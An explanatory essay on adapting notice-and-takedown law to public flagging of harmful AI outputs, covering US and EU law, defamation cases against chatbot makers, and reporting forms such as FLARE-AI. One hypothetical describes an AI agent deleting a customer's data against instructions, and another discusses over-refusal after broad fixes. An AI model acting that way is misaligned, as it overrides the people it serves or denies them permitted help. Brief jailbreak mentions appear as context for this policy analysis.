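# Notice and Takedown as a Model for Public Flagging of Harmful AI Outputs

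## What notice and takedown is, and how flagging an AI output differs

Notice and takedown is a procedure for getting unlawful material off an online service without going to court first. An outsider tells the service that it carries a particular unlawful item. The service then removes the item, or leaves it up and risks liability for it. The best-studied version is section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which deals only with copyright. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 extends the idea to all kinds of illegal material.

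Companies that develop AI models have a similar problem. Their systems answer questions, make pictures and carry out tasks for enormous numbers of people, and some of the results are false, dangerous or unlawful. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting form for AI problems, that developers cannot find every critical fault themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings the developers did not anticipate. Could members of the public who encounter those faults report them to the developer or a regulator and count on a response, much as a film studio can when it finds a pirated copy? Nearly three decades of takedown practice can help answer that question, but only where the procedure does not depend on features of uploaded files that AI outputs lack.

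### The section 512 procedure

Section 512 protects four kinds of service: networks that only transmit data, caches that keep temporary copies, hosts that store what users upload, and search engines and other services that link to material elsewhere. All except the transmission networks must take part in notice and takedown to qualify for protection, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Section 512 of Title 17*. The standard case is a host, such as a video site or a forum.

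A host must first appoint an agent to receive notices, publish the agent's contact details and register them with the Copyright Office, which keeps a public directory. A copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, then sends the agent a written notice containing substantially the following:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- the name of the copyrighted work, or a representative list if the notice concerns several works on one site;
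- the material complained of, with enough information for the host to find it, which often means the exact web address;
- the sender's contact details;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law permits the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

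*Title 17—Copyrights*, which the US government publishes on govinfo, applies the penalty of perjury only to the sender's claim of authority to act for the owner. The sender need only state a good-faith belief that the material infringes. Separately, section 512(f) makes a sender who *knowingly* misrepresents that material infringes liable for damages and legal fees, but it does not cover honest mistakes.

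These formalities let the host find the item. They also establish when the host can no longer claim ignorance, a legal effect that distinguishes a notice from an ordinary complaint. A notice from a copyright owner that falls well short of the requirements does not count as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. But if the notice identifies the work and the material and gives contact details, but lacks, say, a signature, the host can disregard it only after promptly trying to reach the sender or otherwise helping to correct the notice.

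Once a valid notice arrives, the host must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. Congress did not set a specific deadline. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the time allowed depends on the type and size of the service, and larger services generally have to move faster. The host must then promptly tell the uploader that it has done so.

An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, though few do. The counter-notice must identify the material and where it appeared, and give the uploader's name, address and telephone number. The uploader must also consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, agree to accept legal papers from the complainant, and state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the host removed the material through mistake or misidentification. The uploader therefore swears to a belief about the merits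 of the dispute, which the complainant never has to do, and gives a home address to someone who may sue.

The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant reports having filed a lawsuit to stop the infringement. Even if the uploader is in the right and responds within an hour, the material stays down for about two weeks. A video about next Tuesday's election would therefore return only after the vote.

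The host never has to decide whether the material infringes. A court decides if the complainant sues, and otherwise the outcome depends on the paperwork. This makes the procedure practical at scale, but it also allows mistakes.

The U.S. Copyright Office describes compliance with a takedown notice as always voluntary, but services have an incentive to comply. Under the safe harbour, a service that follows the procedure does not owe money damages for its users' infringement. To qualify, it must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, must remove infringing material that it learns of by other routes, and must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It does not have to search for violations. The Congressional Research Service, in *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, calls the arrangement a "grand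 bargain" between the industries that produce creative content and internet companies.

Section 512(g) also protects a host from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, provided the host tells the uploader and honours any counter-notice. A host that removes material is therefore protected against claims from both the copyright holder and the uploader, while a host that leaves it up is safe only if it has judged the law correctly.

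### The European version

Article 16 of the DSA keeps the core of this procedure but widens who may complain and about what. Any person or organisation may notify a hosting service of a specific item they consider illegal, such as hate speech, a counterfeit handbag or a private image shared without consent. Article 16 does not cover material that is harmful but lawful. The notice should explain why the item is illegal, give its exact location, state that the sender believes the notice is accurate and complete, and include the sender's name and email address, except where the complaint concerns child sexual abuse. Under EU law, such a notice gives the host knowledge of the item only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The host must acknowledge the notice, decide on it in a timely and objective way and tell the sender the outcome. Under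 Article 17, it must also give reasons to the user whose material it restricts. These duties apply to every service that stores information provided by its users at their request, including web hosts, cloud storage, social networks and online marketplaces. Small firms must comply too, because their exemption covers later duties on online platforms. The EU requires hosts to run a notice system, whereas US law makes it a condition of a legal protection.

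### The Lumen archive

Much of the evidence on how people use these procedures comes from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices and other removal requests. Wendy Seltzer founded it as Chilling Effects in 2002, while she was a fellow at what is now Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. By mid-2025 it held about 43 million notices referring to almost 10 billion web addresses, according to *Lumen*, a guide to the archive by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat.

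The archive is large but not a random sample, because companies choose whether to contribute. Google contributes the most, while Lumen lists YouTube, Twitter and Reddit as not currently sending notices and GitHub as having paused. Lumen's staff do not check whether notices are genuine or their claims valid, and Lumen's *About Us* explains that some contributors do not indicate whether they acted on a request. Google sends copies of notices regardless of what it did about them. The archive is therefore good evidence of what people ask for, mostly about search results, and much weaker evidence of what recipients do. It also lacks detail on defamation notices, which would be the most useful for studying AI because they most resemble complaints that a chatbot has made a false accusation. Google withholds the sender's name and the exact words complained of from these notices.

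### From uploaded files to AI outputs

"Flag" is the broader term for what a member of the public might send about an AI system: any report that an output or behaviour is harmful, whether or not the report has legal effect. A notice is a formal report that meets set requirements and gives its recipient a legal reason to act. Most flags about AI are not notices today. Four invented cases show the range:

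- A chatbot tells a user that a named private person has a conviction for fraud. The person has none.
- An image generator turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexualised picture.
- A chatbot advises a user to stop taking a medicine that a doctor prescribed.
- An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, with access to files and software) deletes a customer's data after the customer told it not to.

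The safe harbour for hosts covers storage "at the direction of a user", and the European definition of hosting likewise requires that a user provide the information. In the fraud case, the user typed a question and the company's own system composed the accusation, so the answer does not fit easily into either definition. A developer that cannot claim the safe harbour has no reason to follow the procedure required to qualify for it.

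Flagging an AI output and sending a notice differ less once the output leaves the conversation. If somebody posts the sexualised picture on a social network, it becomes an uploaded file with an address and an uploader. An ordinary notice can deal with that copy, but the generator can still make another. Copyright is usually the wrong basis for such a notice. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that a person who appears in a photograph but did not take it most likely cannot send a DMCA notice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law on intimate images, addresses this gap.

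A copyright owner can find a pirated film at its public address, but the false accusation of fraud usually appears in one private conversation, so the person accused, who has the strongest reason to complain, may never learn of it. The user who does see it may believe it. Flags would therefore probably over-represent cases where the user is also the victim, as with the deleted data, and cases where an output has spread beyond the chat. This is an inference from how people use chatbots, and outsiders would struggle to measure the size of the effect because they cannot see unflagged conversations.

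An AI output may also never recur in the same words. Models typically generate text partly at random, and the answer depends on the phrasing of the question, the earlier conversation and the model's version. Deleting the transcript of the fraud conversation does not stop the model from giving a similar answer to the next user who asks. A developer who gets a harmless answer to the same question has not shown that the fault is gone. Section 512 requires the sender to say where the material is, but for a model, the useful information is the conditions that produced the output. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and, because local laws differ, the user's location.

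An AI output also has no equivalent of the uploader who defends a video. A counter-notice requires a person who wants the material back and is willing to sign for it, and no one will sign for the sentence about fraud. But the company's response to a flag can do harm if it is too broad. Suppose the developer reacts to the medicine flag by making its chatbot refuse all questions about coming off a drug. A patient whose doctor has just told them to taper their dose now gets a refusal, with no removed item to point to and no way of knowing that a stranger's flag was the cause. This kind of error, in which a model refuses harmless requests because its safeguards are too broad, is called over-refusal.

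Probably the most important difference is that the recipient of the flag also made the system. A host under section 512 handles a dispute between two outsiders and doesn't need to care much which of them is right, whereas an AI developer handles a complaint about its own product. The developer can do more than a host to fix the problem, since it can retrain the model or filter its outputs as well as delete a file. But it also has more reason to deny the complaint, because accepting it may mean admitting that the product caused harm. Whether it fixes the problem or denies the complaint will vary with the company and the cost of the repair.

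The safe harbour assumes that someone other than the host committed the wrong. The European Union withdraws the protection where the user acts under the provider's authority or control, and the American version excludes hosts that both control infringement and profit from it. A law that shielded AI companies in return for acting on notices would be new, because it would protect them from the consequences of their own product. There may be a case for such a law, but it would have to differ from the case for the 1998 bargain.

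Some flags resemble a takedown notice more than others. The fraud case is the closest, because the claim is specific, much of it can be checked against public court records, and the victim may have grounds to sue for defamation. The medicine case is harder, because the same advice could be dangerous for one patient and right for another, and it may break no law. In the agent case, there is hardly anything to take down because the deletion has already happened. The customer wants the data back and some assurance that the agent will obey next time.

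### Flaws and incidents

The customer in the agent case wants two problems addressed, which researchers who study AI reporting call a flaw and an incident. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist before any harm occurs. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. In this case, the incident is the deletion of the customer's data. The flaw is whatever lets the agent override an instruction, and it remains after the deletion.

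The definitions of "incident" and "flaw" leave some room for argument. If the developer's policy forbids telling patients to stop their medicine, the chatbot's advice counts as an incident even if the user ignored it. If no policy covers the subject, someone has to argue that there is an implicit one before the advice can reveal a flaw. Still, the distinction shows a limit of the takedown model. Takedown deals with items one at a time, which is often enough for a pirated film. A flag about a model usually starts from one incident, but it is useful to everyone else mainly because it may expose a flaw.

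Whether public flagging could work for AI therefore has to be settled stage by stage, along the path that a flag would take:

1. Filing: whether a person can find the right recipient and supply what it needs.
2. Volume: how many flags arrive, and from whom.
3. Errors: how many are mistaken.
4. Abuse: how many people file them in bad faith.
5. Decision: what leads a recipient to act or to sit still.
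6. Remedy: what a developer can change in a model.
7. Appeal: who can object when the change goes too far.
8. Regulator: what a public authority does with the reports that reach it.

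## Laws and proposals that would make AI companies act on notice

A developer can ignore most flags about AI outputs at little legal risk. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to change that, and a few laws already apply. Many American proposals start from cases like false accusations of fraud, because defamation law already treats knowingly repeating a falsehood more harshly than making an honest mistake.

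### Notice-and-blocking

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues that an AI company should have to block a specific false statement once someone has told the company about it. He calls this notice-and-blocking and proposes it in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, part of a draft article he posted online in 2023.

Volokh's argument depends on what the company knows. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. A chatbot's engineers are very unlikely to know that it will invent a fraud conviction for a particular person. But if that person tells the company that no court has a record of the case, someone there does know. If the company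 then lets the chatbot keep repeating the accusation, Volokh argues, it acts with knowledge or recklessness, and even a public figure could sue.

The company could act on a notice without changing the model. Volokh suggests a separate program that checks each answer after the model has written it and deletes any assertion listed in a table. Engineers would write the program once, and each valid notice would add an entry to the table. In the fraud case, the entry would link the person's name to the claim of a fraud conviction, so the chatbot could still discuss the person's job.

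Volokh concedes that a filter based on a simple word search would miss some versions of the accusation, and that a looser one would block harmless mentions of the person. Users can also trick chatbots into evading safeguards, but he thinks this matters little here because the damage comes mainly from people who look up a name wanting accurate information. The law would require only reasonable steps. A company that considers even those impossible should have to prove it, and Volokh doubts that a company whose model scores near the 90th percentile on a bar exam would be unable to check whether an answer mentions a name together with an embezzlement conviction.

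Volokh would not make companies settle genuine disputes about facts. If a chatbot accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject denies it, the company would not have to investigate. The duty would cover fabrications, such as quotations that appear in no source, which staff can check with a search. Checking takes time and money, but newspapers already have to spend both. Volokh cites *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice against a newspaper because nobody there had listened to exculpatory tapes that the plaintiff had made available.

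Notice-and-blocking would give an AI company more work and less protection than section 512 gives a host. Unlike a host, the company would have to decide whether the accusation is false, or risk hiding a real conviction. Reasonable blocking would protect the company only against a claim of knowing defamation, so a private person could still argue that it was negligent before the notice arrived. Volokh accepts in a later instalment, *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, that allowing such suits will lead to many more claims, "sound or not".

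### Notice in the courts

Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) called the case apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint, and it wrongly stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Walters lost in May 2025.

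Judge Tracie Cason ruled against Walters because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, and because Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice. He had also admitted that the output did him no damage. The law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) that he could not recover punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to ask for a correction or retraction first, and he never did.

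The case therefore did not test notice-and-blocking, but it suggests why a specific notice could matter. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake, the ABA Journal reported. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley had expected courts to make a similar distinction. They argued that a company may be liable if it knows its software regularly produces a particular false statement and does nothing, but that general knowledge that the software makes errors may not be enough. If they are right, a flag about a specific statement may be a plaintiff's best evidence of fault.

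Law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the Walters ruling as implying that steps to reduce fabrication rule out actual malice. On that reading, a company might argue that its general precautions excuse it from acting on a specific notice. The ruling does not settle that point, and a Georgia trial court does not bind judges elsewhere.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Meta before suing it in April 2025. He alleged that the company's chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol, and that false statements continued for months after he complained. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether it had responded adequately. Starbuck sued Google that October, again alleging that false statements continued after he objected.

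A notice can prove that a company knew about a false statement without proving that the statement harmed anyone. John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's article for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, agrees that a jury could probably find actual malice if a company could fix a falsehood and ignored compelling evidence of it. He then compares two private individuals. One can prove that an employer rejected their job application because of something a chatbot made up, and has a strong claim. The other hears from a friend that a certain question produces a false accusation, but doesn't know who else has seen it and will struggle to prove any loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company that sued Google over an AI-generated answer, resembles the job applicant because it can point to terminated contracts, as the UK Human Rights Blog notes in *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). Many people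 who flag a false statement about themselves will not have such evidence of loss.

### Safe harbours and narrower duties

A rule that makes a company liable for harmful outputs it knows about gives it a reason not to look for them. Henderson and colleagues warn that developers might avoid checking what their models produce, or leave out any mechanism for human feedback. A developer could also make its complaint form hard to find.

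Their solution is to ignore the company's state of mind in defamation cases about AI. A company would be liable only if it had failed to use standard practices for reducing false speech when designing its system, and a company that followed agreed best practices would get a safe harbour. Those practices might include a takedown procedure for persistent errors. They admit that takedown suits most chatbot answers poorly, but think it could work for results that stay posted on a site. They also want checks to stop people from using unsupported defamation claims to remove true statements. They add that too much liability could lead to systems that say only positive things about people, which might hide accurate information about a sexual predator.

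Under this safe harbour, a company that runs a working complaints procedure would have less to fear from each new notice. Someone would still have to write the best practices and keep them current.

Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes a narrower duty in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025). Purnell starts from section 230, the US law that generally shields online services from liability for what other people post, and argues that it should usually protect chatbot providers too. Volokh thinks it will rarely help them, because their own programs generate the words. Under Purnell's scheme, a provider would lose the shield only if all of these conditions were met:

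1. The model made up a concrete factual claim that no existing source supports.
2. The user did not ask for the claim or supply it.
3. The provider received a notice that identifies the exact prompt and output and explains why the claim is false and defamatory.
4. The claim caused actual reputational or economic harm.
5. The provider failed to remove, correct or otherwise mitigate the claim within a reasonable time.

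The second condition stops people from baiting a chatbot into defaming them. Henderson and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an invented man called Brian Lee. If a user asks what crimes Lee has committed and the chatbot makes up a robbery, the answer is a false statement of fact. If the user asks for a story about a robbery by Brian Lee, the same sentence is fiction. The recipient of a notice therefore needs to see the prompt as well as the output.

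But the person accused of fraud may not have the prompt. A colleague may have mentioned the accusation in passing, or sent a screenshot that cuts off the question. A strict reading of the third condition would exclude many of these people, even when a search of court records would show they were right. Purnell offers the scheme as a possibility and leaves open how a provider should authenticate claimants and whether timely action means correcting one answer or repairing the model.

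### The "transplant rejection" objection

In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Zhang (2024) opposes making any such procedure compulsory. Zhang argues that the copyright version would suffer "transplant rejection" because chatbots do not meet the conditions it relies on. Copyright infringement happens in public, so removing a file can stop it from spreading, but a chatbot usually answers one person in private. Copyright notices rest on fairly objective evidence, while people disagree about which answers are harmful. A host can easily delete a file, but Zhang predicts that an AI company would spend an excessive amount of time adjusting its data and retraining models to satisfy complaints, and that many users would still dislike the answers. Zhang does not object to voluntary feedback channels, which companies already run because they compete for users.

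The objection is weak in the fraud case. Telling one other person is enough for defamation, and that person may be an employer. Staff can check the accusation against court records, and a new entry in Volokh's table should cost far less than retraining. Zhang argues that sceptical readers can check for themselves. When ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, it cited a *Washington Post* article that anyone could have discovered did not exist. But a recruiter with two hundred applications may move on to the next one without checking. Competition for users offers little help either, because the person accused may not be a customer.

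Zhang is more persuasive about the chatbot that advises a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. No list of banned sentences could separate good advice from bad without the patient's history. The privacy argument fails here, though, because the user is the one in danger. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a *New York Times* investigation in which ChatGPT encouraged a vulnerable user to stop taking prescribed medication and take more ketamine.

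Logs may show both the instruction given to the agent and its deletion of the customer's data, so the facts could be clear. The repair would cost more than establishing the facts, since the developer may have to retrain the agent or restrict what it can do for every customer. Zhang's objection is therefore strong against one compulsory procedure for every kind of complaint, but much weaker against a duty limited to specific claims that staff can check and resolve cheaply.

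### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US Congress created a limited duty of this kind for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Platforms had a year to prepare before the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the Act's removal rules (FTC, 2026). The Act covers real photographs and videos shared without consent, as well as "digital forgeries", including images made with AI.

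Under section 3 of the Act, the person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed written request. The request must include enough information to locate the image, a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of.

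The Act is stricter than section 512 because it sets a fixed deadline, and it has fewer safeguards against mistaken removals. It contains no specific penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no right to send a counter-notice. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The FTC says a platform that breaks the rules may face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

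Shortly before enforcement began, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The agency also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for receiving them. The FTC suggests that platforms number each request so the sender can track it. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse, so outsiders can't easily tell how often people misuse the procedure.

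The removal duty applies mainly to services that carry material from users, so the company behind a standalone image generator probably has no duty to stop it from making another sexualised picture of the same person. A new picture also would not count as an identical copy, so the victim would have to find it and send a new request.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

In 2023 Philipp Hacker and other European scholars proposed a much broader duty. They would extend the DSA's notice mechanism to large generative models, along with its trusted flaggers, the expert organisations whose notices a service must handle first. Anyone could then report an illegal output to the developer and expect a decision. The false accusation of fraud might count as illegal, depending on national law, but the advice about medicine might not.

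Hacker and colleagues thought the DSA needed this change because it covers only intermediary services, and a chatbot's answers hardly count as information that a user has provided. As Lorente and Gardhouse recount, Hacker's group also relied on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a host can lose its protected status if it gives up its neutral position, for instance by promoting users' material. A system that writes the material interferes even more than a host that promotes it.

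On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, a category for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had already passed that threshold, averaging 120.4 million monthly users in the six months to the end of September 2025. ChatGPT must meet the extra duties within four months of notification, "by January 2027", according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

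Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or to users' mental well-being. They concern the service as a whole and do not entitle the person accused of fraud to a decision on a complaint. Article 16 would entitle them to one, but it applies only to hosting services. The designation does not settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, because the DSA does not make clear which type of intermediary a search engine is. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "contentious" whether language models fall within the DSA's definitions at all.

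Lorente and Gardhouse argue for treating ChatGPT as a host because it stores users' prompts and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files and can share with others. But they accept that the model's outputs do not meet the definition of hosted material.

Article 16 therefore probably does not cover an ordinary chatbot answer. If a user publishes a custom GPT whose instructions contain the false accusation of fraud, the person accused has a good argument that Article 16 lets them send OpenAI a notice about it. That argument fails if the model makes up the accusation itself. A conversation shared by link is harder to classify, because the user asked OpenAI to store it but the model wrote the accusation.

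The designation could still indirectly lead OpenAI to build a flagging channel as part of its response to systemic risks. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) predicts that reducing the risks of language models will probably require human feedback, especially from trusted flaggers, as well as automated detection. However, such a channel would not give members of the public an Article 16 right to a decision.

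### China's Interim Measures

China has imposed the kind of duty that Article 16 probably lacks. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, hold providers responsible for outputs as producers of the content. Article 15 requires a provider to set up a convenient channel for public complaints, publish its procedure and response times, and tell complainants the outcome. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report it to the authorities.

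The draft that regulators published in April 2023 would have required providers to retrain the model or take similar measures within three months so that it did not produce the reported content again. The final version requires prompt action but sets no deadline for it, so people who complain know when to expect a reply but can't tell when the model will be fixed.

The Measures have no equivalent of the American safe harbour. Authorities can issue a warning or a public reprimand, order corrections by a set date, or suspend the service. The list of prohibited content, which Zhang quotes, is very broad, covering "false or harmful information" as well as incitement to overturn the socialist system. A Chinese user could therefore flag the invented fraud conviction, and perhaps the advice about medicine, but another user could flag an answer that criticises the government. Zhang expects rules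 like these to make providers over-moderate their models, until users receive many apologies and little useful content.

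## How a person reports an AI output today, and what a usable report contains

If a chatbot tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, the user can usually start a report within seconds. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to tap the thumbs-down symbol under the answer, choose "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern", and follow the prompts. OpenAI also has a web form for reporting conversations, shared links and custom GPTs.

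*Report, block, and remove content from Claude* lists several channels for sending reports to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Users report safety issues by e-mail, with "enough detail for us to replicate the issue". They use one form for outputs that break Anthropic's usage policies or local law, and another for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that consistently get past a model's safeguards. The second form covers only jailbreaks that yield information related to biological threats. Shared conversations have their own report button. The user with the medicine advice therefore has to guess whether it is a safety issue or a policy violation before reporting it.

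Reporting can also reduce the user's privacy. The French developer Mistral AI states in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* that anyone who files a report gives the company the right to access the reported input and output to improve its services. That input might include a diagnosis.

### What happens after the user presses send

OpenAI reviews reports with software and staff and tells reporters "as appropriate" whether it took action, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* page. OpenAI says in *The UK Online Safety Act* that it aims to finish reviews within 10 business days and will follow up only if it needs more information or has more to share. Reviewers sometimes decide that an output breaks a different rule from the one the reporter chose, and they close some reports without action, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover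 Letter*.

The actions OpenAI lists include warning users, closing accounts, blocking search results and restricting custom GPTs. These suit cases where a user has misused the product or published something harmful, but they do little for a patient who asked a reasonable question and got a dangerous answer. The list is not exhaustive, and OpenAI says its Model Quality team may also respond to reports with filters that keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources.

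The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's web form in September 2025. Its researchers created an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. They then reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one. Within two weeks they had received one reply, which did not identify the report it concerned (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*).

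The test measured replies, so it can't show whether OpenAI's staff read the other 19 reports or changed anything because of them. But a person who reports dangerous advice and hears nothing doesn't know whether to send more detail, and may not report again.

### Reports through other companies' apps

Many people use a model through an app that another company built. In October 2023, Google Play, the main Android app store, announced that apps with generative AI would need a way to report offensive outputs, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). Google's current policy, *AI-Generated Content*, requires apps to let users flag offensive content without leaving the app. Google also says developers should use these reports to inform their filtering and moderation.

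The rule guarantees users a button for flagging outputs, but it does not guarantee them a reply. The flag goes to the app's developer, who may be using another company's model and be unable to retrain it. The rule does not require the developer to forward the flag to the company that can retrain the model.

Ron Aquino, who works on trust and safety at Google, advises app developers to use feedback and failed prompts to adjust their own safeguards. Aquino also writes in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that Google works with specialist organisations and AI safety research groups through a Priority Flagger Program to find apps involved in intimate-image abuse.

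### Why bug bounties exclude most harmful answers

Some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find security faults in their systems. OpenAI runs its programme through Bugcrowd, and Google has its own. Longpre and colleagues found that these programmes often exclude harmful content and misuse. Google, for instance, sorts attacks that use prompts into four categories, accepts three of them in its programme and sends content violations elsewhere. Anthropic had a bounty for faults in model safety, but only for people it invited.

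Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a distinction that helps explain why. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the term "security vulnerability" for a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could exploit to cause concrete harm, and that has a feasible technical fix. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category. The medicine advice involves no attacker and has no obvious technical fix, so the user would probably have to use the ordinary complaint form.

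### What 12 reporting systems ask for

That form may also offer the reporter less than the forms for specialists do. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, four of them run by developers and the rest by security bodies, incident databases and other organisations. They found large differences:

- Three of the 12 let reporters remain anonymous.
- The number of required fields ranged from 4 to as many as 20, and the total number from 7 to 53.
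- Eight had a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations.
- Nine had a way to make a reported problem public.
- One gave guidance on what to do about child sexual abuse material.

Of the 12 forms, only OpenAI's general content form lacked all four of these features: anonymity, a sharing process, a route to publication and guidance on child abuse material. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form for security researchers had a sharing process and a route to publication.

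Even a formal process for sharing reports may not get them to other developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants every affected company to know must usually contact each one. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

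The lack of guidance on child sexual abuse material can put a well-meaning reporter in legal danger. Someone who sees an image generator produce such material may want to attach the image as proof, but possessing or submitting it can be a crime, even if it is synthetic. Child-safety organisations recommended sending the evidence only to specialist authorities and separately telling the AI reporting system which model produced it.

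Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to assign and investigate each case. Many of the AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and ordinary users are even less likely to know. Because the experts came from AI companies, universities, security bodies and similar organisations, the consultation is much better evidence of what professionals need than of why a frightened patient might abandon a form.

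### The FLARE-AI form

FLARE-AI is the researchers' attempt to satisfy both groups. It accepts reports about any general-purpose AI system and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions follow, so the user reporting the medicine advice does not have to describe an attacker's methods. A "yes" to the third question stops the normal report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

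Only six of the form's fields are compulsory, covering the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, and a reporter who can't identify the model can choose "unknown". People who know more can take a longer path with up to 30 fields. The form asks separately about severity for one person and for society, because a slight tendency to flatter users may do little harm in one conversation but a great deal across millions.

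In the eighth and last step, the reporter downloads the report as a machine-readable file and chooses who should receive it. The system suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases based on the reporter's earlier answers. By default it does not keep a copy, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

FLARE-AI's design is more developed than its ability to deliver reports. When it launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. For other recipients, it produced a list and a file that the reporter could send.

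One of FLARE-AI's connections is to the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies respond to software vulnerabilities. Its experts review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give a flaw an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An identifier is valuable for a security fault that affects several products, but it will probably do less for bad medical advice. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor the university says how many reports reached a recipient or led to a repair.

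### How often the output recurs

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard AI flaw report in 2025. Longpre and Appel summarise its contents in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: the system, the relevant times, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates and tags that help staff set priorities. They also propose a central body to pass these reports to everyone affected.

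For flaws in a model's outputs, they recommend including a measure of statistical validity, which is how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts. Suppose the user asks the medicine question in 20 fresh conversations, and the chatbot gives the dangerous advice in six. The observed rate is 30%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 52%, but the developer now has good evidence that the answer was not a one-off.

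Rare failures are much harder to confirm. If the advice appears once in every 100 answers, an engineer who tries the question 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of never seeing it. The engineer would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The measured rate also depends on which prompts count as relevant. If six of 20 answers to one wording are bad, the share of all patients asking about the medicine who will get bad advice may differ from 30%. A useful report would therefore include the wording of each trial as well as the total.

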